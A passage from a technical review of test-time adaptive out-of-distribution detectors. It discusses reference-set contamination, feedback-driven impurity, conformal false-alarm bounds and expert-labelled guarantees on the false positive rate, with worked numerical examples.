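*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for medical images that has no outlier set. The detector starts from Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which compares an image with the ID category names and uses the highest category probability as its score. If that probability is at least 0.7, PROTON stores the image's features under the predicted category. It keeps the features of the latest 100 images per category and averages them into a prototype. Once every category has at least five images, PROTON scores an image by combining its MCM score with its similarity to the nearest prototype.

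This is closer to a nearest-neighbour detector that collects its own ID data than to a density-ratio rule. It can show that an image is unlike the ID images seen so far, but it never learns what outliers look like.

Das and colleagues tested PROTON on photographs of the retina, with healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy as the ID categories. The table gives AUROC.

| Outliers | MCM | PROTON |
|---|---|---|
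| Other eye diseases | 53.9% | 62.7% |
| Ultra-wide-field retinal images | 42.4% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.4% | 84.5% |

The photographs of other eye diseases are the closest to near outliers in the usual sense, because they differ from the training photographs only in the disease shown. PROTON improves on them by 9 points, but it still ranks them poorly, and its reported FPR@95 is still 79%. The largest gain is on ultra-wide-field images, which come from a different kind of camera. The model makes confident predictions on these images, but their features lie away from those of ordinary retinal photographs.

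The 0.7 limit can't exclude an outlier that the model confidently assigns to a category, although Das and colleagues say that it keeps outliers out of the ID set. PROTON's results on ultra-wide-field images suggest that this matters. Its AUROC falls from 67.4% when 90% of the stream is ID to 58.5% when 30% is and 50.9% when 10% is. PROTON loses most of its advantage when outliers are common, unlike *TINS* and CoEvo, which lose most of theirs when outliers are rare.

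## What happens when wrong decisions enter the reference sets?

A detector that collects its own reference samples also collects its own mistakes, and the outlier share determines how many. In the running example, the fixed rule at −1.96 and 1.96 flags 53% of outliers and 5% of ID values. If the detector stores every value it flags, and outliers make up a fraction $\pi$ of the test stream, their share of the low-confidence set is

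$$\frac{0.53\,\pi}{0.53\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)} .$$

| Outlier share of the stream | Outliers in the low-confidence set | Stored values above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 96% |
| 10% | 54% | 77% |
| 1% | 10% | 55% |

Flagging multiplies the odds that a value is an outlier by about 10.6, whatever the share of outliers, so even odds become 10.6 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 9. The last column matters because the ratio rule halved the FPR mainly by using the side on which outliers lie. When outliers make up 1% of the values, the stored values fall almost evenly on both sides.

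A stricter storage limit barely helps. The multiplier peaks at about 13, when the detector stores only values more than 2.4 from 0, and drops to about 8 at a limit of 3, because the ID distribution has wider tails than the outlier distribution. So no limit can raise outliers above 59% of the set when they make up 10% of the stream, or above 12% when they make up 1%.

### The outliers that the set leaves out

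Even a set with no ID values would be a biased sample, because it holds only outliers the first rule rejected. In the running example, the rejected outliers average 2.37, while the outliers the rule accepts average 1.58.

The mixture derivation given earlier requires every input to have the same chance of entering the sample. Here that chance is 0 for values between −1.96 and 1.96, and 1 for values outside that range. A perfect estimate of the ratio of stored values to ID values would therefore be 0 for every accepted value, so it could not identify any outliers among them. It could only be used to accept some flagged values, such as the ID values below −1.96, which would allow a stricter threshold on the right.

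Real detectors do better than this because their estimates are not exact. A nearest-neighbour score also changes for inputs near the stored ones, so the detector can catch missed outliers that resemble those already caught.

*Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) describes a detector for graphs (data made up of nodes and links) that stores the presumed outliers most similar to ID data. This reduces the bias but stores more ID samples by mistake. In the running example with a 10% outlier share, 48% of the flagged values that lie between 1.96 and 2.16 from 0 are outliers, compared with 57% of those farther out.

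### How wrong entries lead to more wrong entries

Stored mistakes can also affect what the detector stores next. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) analyses detectors that add a fixed fraction of every batch of inputs to an outlier set. They choose the inputs that look most like outliers, judged partly by similarity to that same set. Once an ID image enters the set, similar ID images look more like outliers and are more likely to be added too.

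More ID inputs enter the outlier set when outliers arrive in bursts. Suppose a detector stores the tenth of each batch that it ranks as most outlying, and a tenth of the stream consists of outliers. If the outliers arrive evenly, a perfect ranking could fill the set with only outliers. If they arrive in blocks that fill whole batches, nine batches in ten contain no outliers, but the detector still stores a tenth of each. At least 90% of the set will then be ID, however well the detector ranks its inputs.

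Balachandran tracks the set's impurity $\rho$, the fraction of its members that are ID. If a batch adds $m$ inputs, $w$ of them ID, and brings the set to size $n$, then

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + \frac{m}{n}\left(\frac{w}{m} - \rho\right).$$

Impurity thus moves towards the ID fraction of the newest entries. Let $q(\rho)$ be the expected value of that fraction when the current impurity is $\rho$, and suppose it follows a straight line, $q(\rho) = a + b\rho$, up to a maximum of 1. Here $a$ is the error rate of a clean set, and $b$ measures how strongly existing errors produce new ones. Impurity settles where $q(\rho)=\rho$:

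$$\rho^* = \begin{cases} \min\!\left(\dfrac{a}{1-b},\,1\right) & \text{if } b<1,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } b\ge 1 \text{ and } a>0. \end{cases}$$

For example, if $a$ is 0.02, the set ends up 2% ID with no feedback, 4% with $b=0.5$ and 20% with $b=0.9$. At $b=1$ it eventually becomes entirely ID, however small $a$ is. Balachandran compares $b$ to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

The proof assumes that the detector keeps adding inputs, that the number added is known before each batch, and that the expected error of the next entries depends only on impurity. In a stream with bursts, $q$ is an average over quiet and busy periods. If $q$ were S-shaped, the theory would predict that impurity could jump suddenly at one outlier share and not fall back at that same share. The experiments did not test this.

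### What the measurements support

Balachandran fitted the line to 4.3 million stored inputs from 96 combinations of network, ID data and outliers, covering images, text and scanned documents. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted values using the formula above.

| Outlier share | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
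| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When outliers are rare, feedback has little effect. At an outlier share of 1%, 94% of new entries would be ID even if the set were clean, because the detector must store something from every batch. Feedback has the largest effect at a 50% share, where it raises impurity from 2% to 20%. None of these slopes reaches 1, so the runaway case remains theoretical for the outlier sets in this study.

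The paper puts more emphasis on the slope for all streams combined, 0.947, which it describes as nearly critical. But a reference set without any feedback also comes to match the mix of inputs it stores, so pooling streams with different outlier shares would produce a slope near 1 anyway. Balachandran acknowledges that the figure reflects the fixed-fraction storage rule.

The paper also defines a critical outlier share, the lowest share at which predicted impurity reaches 50%. It reports that the predicted critical share was within about a factor of three of the observed one in all 96 combinations. This is weak evidence for the theory, because impurity was highest at the lowest share tested, 1%.

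The damage itself is better established. In streams with bursts and at most 10% outliers, the detector modelled on OODD averaged an AUROC 0.163 lower than the same detector without adaptation, and more than 90% of its outlier set was ID. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. Storing a smaller fraction of each batch reduced the loss but didn't remove it. In a smaller test, the loss was 0.08 when the detector stored 5% of each batch and 0.37 when it stored half.

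Balachandran uses "false positive" for an ID input flagged by mistake, so the paper's "FPR" is a false alarm rate. That rate fell towards zero for the OODD-style detector because it had almost stopped flagging anything, so it also accepted nearly all outliers.

The two detectors named in the study do not store a fixed fraction of each batch. AdaODD stores inputs whose scores cross a limit, so a batch of ordinary ID inputs adds only a few suspects, though these still affect later scores. The study's version of AdaODD lost only 0.026 AUROC, but it adds inputs to the ID set and has no weighted suspects, so this result is weak evidence about AdaODD's low-confidence set.

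OODD's queue has no such feedback, but it can still fill with ID inputs. When Yang and colleagues tested it with only 100 outliers among 10,000 ID images, outliers could have made up at most 5% of a queue of the usual size. AUROC still stabilized, so a very impure set does not always cause collapse. However, the test used shuffled images and did not include long runs without outliers. They also found that a very large queue collects more ID images and detects outliers less well.

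### Cutting the feedback loop

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, selects inputs to store by comparing each one with a fixed reserve of known ID samples. It doesn't use the outlier set for this selection, so inputs stored by mistake can't lead to more mistakes. WARDEN stores an input only if no more than about 0.6% of ID samples look at least as much like outliers as that input does, and the limit becomes stricter when few inputs in the batch qualify.

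With the paper's batches of 64 and reserve of 1,500, the theory bounds the average number of wrong entries at 0.62 per batch. In the main tests, ID inputs never made up more than 11.1% of the set. The bound requires new ID inputs to follow the same distribution as the reserve, but it holds even if an adversary chooses the outliers.

The strict limit also means WARDEN learns little. Its formula requires at least nine inputs in a batch of 64 to qualify before WARDEN stores any, so it never learns from an isolated outlier. In the running example, it would store almost nothing even from a batch of only outliers, because few of them lie beyond nearly all the reserve values.

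WARDEN ranks inputs exactly as the detector without adaptation does, so its AUROC is unchanged by design. It uses the outlier set only as a second reason to flag an input, and this caught a median of 0.000 more outliers. Because WARDEN splits the permitted false alarms between two tests, its FPR was a median of 11 percentage points higher than that of the original score with the whole allowance.

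In an attack test that shows the limits of the protection, Balachandran moved the outliers' features closer and closer to those of ID samples. WARDEN's FPR rose from 38.5% to 99.6%, even though false alarms did not increase and the outlier set stayed clean.

### Setting a threshold without labels

A detector that never adapts can fail too, because ID inputs may change after training. In Balachandran's tests, thresholds meant to flag 10% of ID inputs flagged 19.4% of new ones. The proposed correction, CDC, resets the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs.

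Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false alarm rate and $\hat\pi$ an upper estimate of the outlier share. CDC flags at most a fraction $\alpha(1-\hat\pi)$ of the recent inputs, less an allowance for sampling error. Even if every flagged input were ID,

$$\text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(1-\hat\pi)}{1-\pi} \;\le\; \alpha \qquad \text{whenever } \hat\pi \ge \pi .$$

The method counts each outlier it catches as a false alarm, which makes it cautious. Suppose outliers make up 10% of the stream in the running example, CDC is given this exact share, and $\alpha$ is 10%. It can then flag up to 9% of the stream, which puts its thresholds at about −2.0 and 2.0. The false alarm rate is 4.5% and the FPR is 50%. Someone with labelled ID data could use the full 10% allowance, with thresholds at −1.645 and 1.645, and get an FPR of 24%.

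CDC estimates the outlier share from how many inputs look ordinary. Without drift, half of new ID inputs should look more typical than the median training sample, so a shortfall suggests outliers. The estimate is high enough if, across the stream, drift makes more ID inputs look unusual than there are outliers that look ordinary. Nobody can check this without labels. An operator can avoid relying on it by setting a maximum outlier share in advance, but the guarantee then fails if the true share exceeds that maximum.

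CDC kept false alarms below 10% in all 1,695 tests with appreciable drift and at most 10% outliers, with an average of 4.2%. In the median test, it caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled, up-to-date ID data.

The proof also requires the recent inputs to be independent draws from the current stream, and inputs that arrive in bursts are not independent. CDC met its target in all 840 tests with bursts, but the version of the guarantee that covers bursts is too weak to use. For 4,000 recent inputs and bursts of up to 100, the sampling allowance alone is about 40%, so a detector with a 10% limit on false alarms could not flag anything.

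### Two streams that look identical

Balachandran also proves that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a threshold flagged 10% of ID inputs during training. The next 1,000 inputs include 145 beyond it, and there are two possible explanations:

- All 1,000 inputs are ID, but the ID distribution has drifted and now puts 14.5% of its probability beyond the threshold.
- The ID distribution is unchanged. Of 950 ID inputs, 95 lie beyond the threshold, and the other 50 are outliers distributed exactly like that tail.

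The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so no procedure without labels can tell them apart. Keeping false alarms to 10% under the first explanation means flagging at most 100 of the 145. Under the second, the detector then catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the outliers. In general, the highest share it can catch is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)} .$$

| Outlier share | Highest share caught | Lowest FPR | CDC's median catch, relative to labelled calibration |
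|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8% | 81% |
| 5% | 69% | 31% | 75% |
| 10% | 53% | 47% | 54% |

With labels, the detector could have caught all of these outliers at the same false alarm limit. CDC's results can exceed the limit because the test outliers were not distributed like the ID tail. As Balachandran points out, results close to the limit therefore don't prove that CDC is nearly optimal.

An unlabelled mixture of ID inputs and outliers can be used to learn how to rank outliers if new ID inputs still follow the training distribution. The result means that if the distribution of new ID inputs can change in any way, an excess of inputs in the tail no longer shows that outliers are present. CDC's certificate applies only to false alarms and gives no upper bound on the FPR.

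### When adaptation helps

Balachandran found that adding thousands of correctly identified ID samples changed AUROC by less than 0.005, and concluded that adaptation does not improve ranking on the features tested. Other starting points leave more room for improvement. Hu and colleagues' detector, which starts from text alone, had the lowest FPR on near ImageNet outliers in the comparison above.

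That detector has safeguards similar to WARDEN's. The NegLabel score that selects its images never changes, so a wrong update can't affect later selections. The detector also takes smaller steps as more images arrive, which limits the effect of any single mistake.

Hu and colleagues also tested it with ID images that differ in style from ordinary photographs. Its average FPR95 was 10.7% with sketches as the ID data, compared with 27.4% for NegLabel, which does not adapt. With ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the figures were 21.0% and 43.2%. Because the threshold for FPR95 is set separately for each ID collection, these tests show better ranking under a change in style, but not that a threshold chosen beforehand would still work.

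Limiting the size of the reference set offers less protection. In Balachandran's model, a full set that discards old members at random gradually loses its past mistakes, but it settles at the same impurity $\rho^*$ as before. A size limit therefore helps a detector recover only after the stream improves. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026), which concerns classification, gives each category its own limited memory so that common categories can't push out rare ones.

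A wider storage margin protects ID acceptance in AdaODD, but at the cost in FPR that Zhang and colleagues found on ImageNet.

*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) provides a comparison with methods that update the network itself. Its main image stream was half CIFAR-10 images and half house numbers, all distorted by effects such as noise and blur. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on ID images, the AUROC for detecting outliers, and the share of outliers that each method's own filter rejected.

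| Method | ID accuracy | AUROC | Outliers rejected by its filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | – |
| Tent (no filter) | 85.3% | 70.0% | 0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 68% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 9% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 77% |

All four methods improved classification, but two made outlier detection worse. A better filter was not enough to prevent this. SoTTA rejected far more outliers than SAR but had a much lower AUROC. UniEnt leaves out suspected outliers and also trains the network to be less confident about them, which may explain its gain even though its filter missed 23% of the outliers.

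Li and Shelhamer then varied the share of outliers, using distorted ImageNet images and related objects from outside ImageNet's categories. They report that more outliers made every detection measure worse, but in their own figures UniEnt's AUROC rose from 47% to 54% as the share increased from 25% to 75%. These values are close to guessing, so UniEnt was not a useful detector at any of these shares.

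Placing one to three batches of outliers between batches of ID images did little further harm to most methods. But at least half of that stream was outliers, so the test does not cover the long runs of ID inputs that caused most of the wrong entries in Balachandran's experiments.

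## Can a limit on the false positive rate be guaranteed in use?

A developer can guarantee a limit on the FPR only with information about the outliers that arrive during use. Experts can provide this information by labeling inputs during use, or, under stronger assumptions, a known limit on the share of outliers can provide it. A limit on false alarms can be guaranteed using ID data alone, because false alarms are errors on ID inputs.

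### A limit on false alarms

Suppose a developer sets aside 999 ID inputs not used in training and ranks each new input's score among their scores. If the new input comes from the same distribution, all 1,000 possible ranks are equally likely. Flagging inputs in the 50 lowest ranks therefore gives a false alarm rate of 5%, averaged over possible sets of 999 inputs. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the general form of this result, which holds for any score. A random score would also meet this limit, but its FPR, the share of OOD inputs it accepts as ID, would be 95%.

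A recent example is SITN, a detector introduced in *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026). It uses a generative model that can convert an image into noise and back. If the model is perfect, the 3,072 numbers of an ID image become independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN runs two tests on a new image's noise, one for the bell shape and one for regular patterns, and uses the more unusual result as its score. It uses half of a calibration set to put the two tests on a common scale and the other half to set the threshold.

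With $n$ calibration images and a target of $\alpha$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

For 5,000 images, a target of 5% and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 20%. This is loose, since the measured rate on CIFAR-10 test images was close to the target. The ranking argument, applied to the second half of the calibration set alone, also gives 5% on average.

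Bomatter and colleagues promise "strict control of false positive rates" in their abstract, but they use "false positive" for a flagged ID image. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, SITN had an AUROC of 0.946 on house numbers and 0.671 on celebrity faces. The false alarm limit is the same for both, though SITN separates the faces much less well. Bomatter and colleagues state that, without outlier data or an assumption about how outliers relate to ID data, they can't control the share of outliers accepted. In the running example, FPRs ranged from 0% to nearly 100% at the same 5% false alarm rate. Even the false alarm limit can fail if ID inputs change after calibration, as they did in Balachandran's tests.

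### Using a known outlier share

An early method limits the FPR without labelling any outliers. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, compare a sample of ID inputs with an unlabelled sample in which a known share $\pi$ are outliers. The share of unlabelled inputs that a threshold accepts is $(1-\pi)\,\text{TPR} + \pi\,\text{FPR}$, so

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - (1-\pi)\,\text{TPR}}{\pi}.$$

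If 10% of the inputs are outliers and a threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 86% of the unlabelled ones, its FPR is 5%. If sampling error raises the measured 86% to 87%, the estimated FPR rises to 15%. The estimate divides by the outlier fraction $\pi$, so a small $\pi$ magnifies sampling errors, and the required sample size grows roughly as $1/\pi^2$.

Suppose a developer wants an FPR of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and aims for 1% to leave room for sampling error. The theorem then requires about 490,000 ID inputs and as many unlabelled ones if 10% of the unlabelled inputs are outliers, or 54 million of each if only 1% are. In simulations with at most 10,000 of each, the method often caught fewer than the intended 95% of outliers, especially when samples were small and outliers were rare.

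An upper bound on the share is enough if outliers tend to receive lower scores than ID inputs, though a bound that is too high causes extra false alarms. Liu and colleagues also assume that future outliers follow the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample.

### Labels for flagged inputs and random checks

Vishwakarma and colleagues have experts label inputs while the detector is in use. An expert examines every flagged input, as a radiologist would, and a random fraction $p$ of the accepted ones. Without the random checks, the experts would never see an outlier that the detector had accepted.

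Accepted outliers are underrepresented among the labels, so each one counts $1/p$ times. If $s_u$ is the score of input $u$, the estimated FPR at a threshold $\lambda$ is

$$\widehat{\text{FPR}}_t(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{u} w_u\,\mathbf{1}\{s_u > \lambda\}.$$

The sum runs over the outliers that experts have identified by time $t$, and $N_t$ is the number of outliers so far. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{s_u>\lambda\}$ is 1 if the threshold would accept the outlier and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_u$ is 1 if the detector flagged the outlier and $1/p$ if a random check found it.

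For example, suppose 200 outliers arrive, the detector accepts 10 of them, and $p$ is 0.2. Experts find two of the 10 on average. Each of these counts five times, so the estimate is $10/200$, the correct FPR of 5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 2 out of 192 labelled outliers, or about 1%.

The proof that this estimate is unbiased requires $N_t$ to include accepted outliers that nobody checked, but the system can't count those. Dividing by only the 192 labelled outliers would give 5.2%, which errs on the safe side by overestimating the rate. ASAT, the later method by Yamada and colleagues, instead divides by the sum of the weights, which here is $190 + 2\times5 = 200$.

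The estimate still varies by chance, so the system adds a margin $\psi_t$:

$$\psi_t = \sqrt{\frac{3c_t}{N_t}\left[2\ln\ln\!\left(\frac{3c_tN_t}{2}\right)+\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}\right]}, \qquad c_t = 1-b_t+\frac{b_t}{p^2}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of candidate thresholds, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and $b_t$ is the share of outliers that came from random checks. The factor $c_t$ widens the margin because a few heavily weighted outliers make the estimate less stable.

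For an FPR limit $L$, the system uses the lowest threshold that passes with the margin included:

$$\hat\lambda_t = \min\big\{\lambda : \widehat{\text{FPR}}_t(\lambda)+\psi_t \le L\big\}.$$

The lowest such threshold accepts the most ID inputs and so sends the fewest to experts. If no threshold passes, the system flags everything.

Once enough outliers have arrived, the margin covers all candidate thresholds and all times together. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow because the system recalculates the threshold after every input and chooses among many candidates. With enough attempts, some threshold would pass by luck. The proof holds even though earlier thresholds determine which inputs experts see. If the outliers' distribution stays the same, the FPR remains within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$.

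In simulations and on CIFAR images, Vishwakarma and colleagues kept the FPR below 5% while the outliers stayed the same. A version without a margin exceeded the limit. For the margin, they used smaller constants than the proof requires, tuned on simulated coin tosses so that the average failure rate stayed below 5%. This tuning doesn't establish the proof's guarantee at all times.

### How long before the detector can accept anything

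At first the margin is larger than the limit, so an expert must label every input. The number of inputs that suffices to end this phase is

$$T = \frac{2C_1}{\pi L^2}\ln\!\left(\frac{4C_2}{\delta}\ln\frac{C_3}{L}\right)+\frac{1}{\pi^2}\ln\frac{4}{\delta},$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, the first term quadruples when the limit $L$ is halved and doubles when the outlier share $\pi$ is halved. The second term allows for bad luck in how many outliers arrive.

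Vishwakarma and colleagues measured the wait in simulations with a 5% limit. The last column shows how many inputs it took for the FPR to come within 1 percentage point of the limit. At that point, the detector was no longer much stricter than necessary.

| Outlier share | Inputs before the first threshold passed | Outliers among them | Inputs until FPR was near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 93,011 |
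| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 40,240 |

The system needs about 354 outliers in every case, so the wait depends on how quickly they arrive. The effect of the limit also agrees with the formula. In a similar simulation by Yamada and colleagues, tightening the limit from 5% to 1% lengthened the wait by a factor of 26, from 2,534 inputs to 66,004.

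These waits are short because the constants were tuned. The proved margin falls to 5% only after about 16,600 outliers, with $\delta=0.2$ as in the experiments and 1,000 candidate thresholds. If 10% of inputs are outliers, experts would have to label about 166,000 inputs before the detector could accept one on its own.

Checking a single threshold would require far fewer outliers. If a developer fixed one threshold in advance and it flagged all of 59 randomly drawn outliers, the developer could be 95% confident that the threshold's FPR was below 5%. The larger numbers allow the developer to search for a threshold and keep adjusting it.

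### The price of overlap

A guarantee doesn't reduce overlap, so a strict FPR limit can require many false alarms. In the running example, an FPR of 5% requires a cutoff at

$$2 - 0.5\times1.645 \approx 1.18 .$$

A detector that flags values above 1.18 accepts $\Phi(1.18)$, or about 88%, of ID values, which is nearly the density-ratio rule's maximum. The detector based on distance from 0 also flags values below −1.18, so it accepts only 76%.

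| FPR limit | Cutoff | TPR, flagging large values only | TPR, flagging by distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.36 | 91% | 83% |
| 5% | 1.18 | 88% | 76% |
| 1% | 0.84 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.45 | 68% | 35% |

Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, 10% of them outliers, and experts label every flagged input and a fifth of the accepted ones. At an FPR of 5%, the one-sided detector needs about 362 labels and the two-sided detector about 448, so a better score saves expert time without weakening the limit. The one-sided detector halves the false alarms, from 215 to 108, but the number of labels falls by less because the 95 correctly flagged outliers still need labels and there are more accepted inputs to check.

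### Relearning the score

ASAT learns a better score from the outliers that experts identify. Yamada and colleagues train a small network on the classifier's features, using stored ID images and the labelled outliers. The training objective rewards accepting ID images and penalizes accepting outliers. If the new score ranks more ID images above the outliers, the threshold that accepts 5% of outliers rejects fewer ID images.

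Training also produces a threshold, but ASAT discards it because its FPR might exceed the limit. ASAT then calculates a safe threshold using Vishwakarma and colleagues' method, and adopts the new score only if it raises the estimated TPR by more than an allowance for sampling error. The margin must be slightly wider than before because it has to cover every score the system adopts.

The proof covers only a "calibration-safe" variant, in which the threshold for a new score depends only on outliers that experts label after the network finishes training. The previous score stays in use until there are enough of these outliers for the new one. The experiments used the same outliers for training and calibration, adopted new scores immediately and used tuned constants. A network may separate the outliers it trained on better than new ones, so reusing them for calibration could make the estimated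 FPR too low.

The safe variant would also slow learning. In the experiments, the system could at first train a new score after every 100 new outliers. In the simulations, it needed about 500 outliers before any threshold passed, even with tuned constants. If each new score needed a similar number of fresh outliers, the system couldn't start using a new score every 100 outliers.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 as the ID data, with an outlier share of 20% and a 5% limit on the false positive rate, and checked 20% of accepted images. The outliers were either CIFAR-100 alone or a mixture of CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365. The researchers started from two scores, nearest-neighbour distance and an energy score computed from the classifier's outputs, and repeated each of the four tests five times.

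ASAT and the method that adapts only the threshold both kept the FPR below 5% in all four tests. A fixed threshold set at 95% TPR had a much higher FPR. ASAT started more slowly because of its wider margin but eventually had the higher TPR in every test. Yamada and colleagues report that ASAT improved TPR by over 40% when it started from the energy score, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points. ASAT also did better with ImageNet-1K as the ID data.

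They also trained an ordinary classifier of the same size on the labelled ID images and outliers. It learned to separate the two groups but exceeded the 5% limit, because its training did not enforce it.

In a simulation with normally distributed scores and a 5% limit on the FPR, ASAT had an FPR of 4.2% and a TPR of 87.4% after 100,000 inputs. The highest possible TPR at that limit was 89.1%. With a 1% limit, its TPR was only 49.6%, against a possible 71.1%, because the sampling margin took up most of the permitted 1%. Each input was a single number and the score was a straight-line function of it, so relearning the score could hardly improve the ranking. The simulation therefore measures how much the guarantee lowers the TPR, but doesn't test how much a better score would raise it.

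### When the outliers change

Both proofs assume that the distribution of outliers stays the same. Changes in the share of outliers or in the ID distribution don't affect the FPR at a fixed score and threshold, though a change in the ID distribution can lower the TPR. If new outliers resemble ID inputs more closely than the old ones, the existing threshold accepts too many of them until the estimate reflects the change.

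Yamada and colleagues changed the outliers after 50,000 inputs. Moving from far to near outliers temporarily pushed the FPR above the 5% limit, while the reverse change did not. When the outliers changed from Places365 to CIFAR-100, the FPR at first exceeded the limit by more with ASAT than with the fixed-score method, because ASAT had adapted to the old outliers. ASAT then brought the FPR back below the limit and reached a higher TPR.

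The reported FPR understates how high the FPR rises during such a violation because it is an average over the latest 50,000 inputs. If the FPR were 50% for 2,000 inputs and 4% for the other 48,000, and outliers were spread evenly among them, the average would be 5.8%.

Both methods can react faster if they base their estimates on only the most recent outliers. A shorter window drops old outliers sooner but leaves a wider margin. With the constants that Vishwakarma and colleagues used, a window of 5,000 outliers leaves a margin of at least 1.4 percentage points, so the system must keep its estimated FPR at or below 3.6%.

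The experiments also included a restart. When the estimated FPR minus the margin exceeds the limit, the system empties its window and sends every input to an expert again. This stops the violation once the system detects it, but it requires another long period of full labelling and can't protect against outliers that pass before detection.

### Expert time and wrong labels

In the simulation with a 5% limit, ASAT needed 46,229 labels for 100,000 inputs, although only about 20,000 were outliers. Checking 5% of accepted inputs instead of 20% lowered the total to 36,235 and barely changed the TPR or FPR. But with fewer checks, it would take longer to discover a new kind of outlier that the detector accepts.

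*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has experts label at most 5% of inputs. It sends them images that score just above an estimated boundary between ID images and outliers, then stores the labelled images in two reference sets. It adjusts later scores according to which set a new image resembles more. Across four medical benchmarks, this lowered OODD's average FPR95 from 72.6% to 60.3%. FPR95 fell from 51% to 22% on one set of tissue images, but by only 2 points on one set of skin images.

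These results don't guarantee a limit on the FPR. The labelled images are not a random sample with known selection probabilities, so Ye and colleagues can't use the $1/p$ weighting to estimate how many outliers pass. Their experiments also used benchmark labels in place of physicians, so they don't show what happens when experts make mistakes.

Such mistakes could undermine a guarantee. Suppose experts recognise every flagged outlier but miss half of the accepted outliers they check, which is plausible because accepted outliers look more like ID inputs. If the true FPR is 10%, the estimate would be about 5.3%, and more labels of the same quality would not correct the error.

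The opposite mistake, labeling ID inputs as outliers, makes the detector too strict. If experts mislabel 1% of ID inputs this way in a stream with 10% true outliers, those inputs make up about 8% of everything labeled an outlier. In the running example, keeping the estimated FPR at 5% would then reduce the TPR from 88% to about 60%, even before adding a sampling margin. Yamada and colleagues assume correct labels and leave a guarantee under label errors to future work.

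Even with perfect labels, the limit applies only to outliers as a whole. If 4% of them came from one rare disease, a detector could accept every scan showing that disease and still have an FPR below 5%. Protecting patients with the disease would require a separate limit and enough labelled examples to estimate the FPR for that disease.
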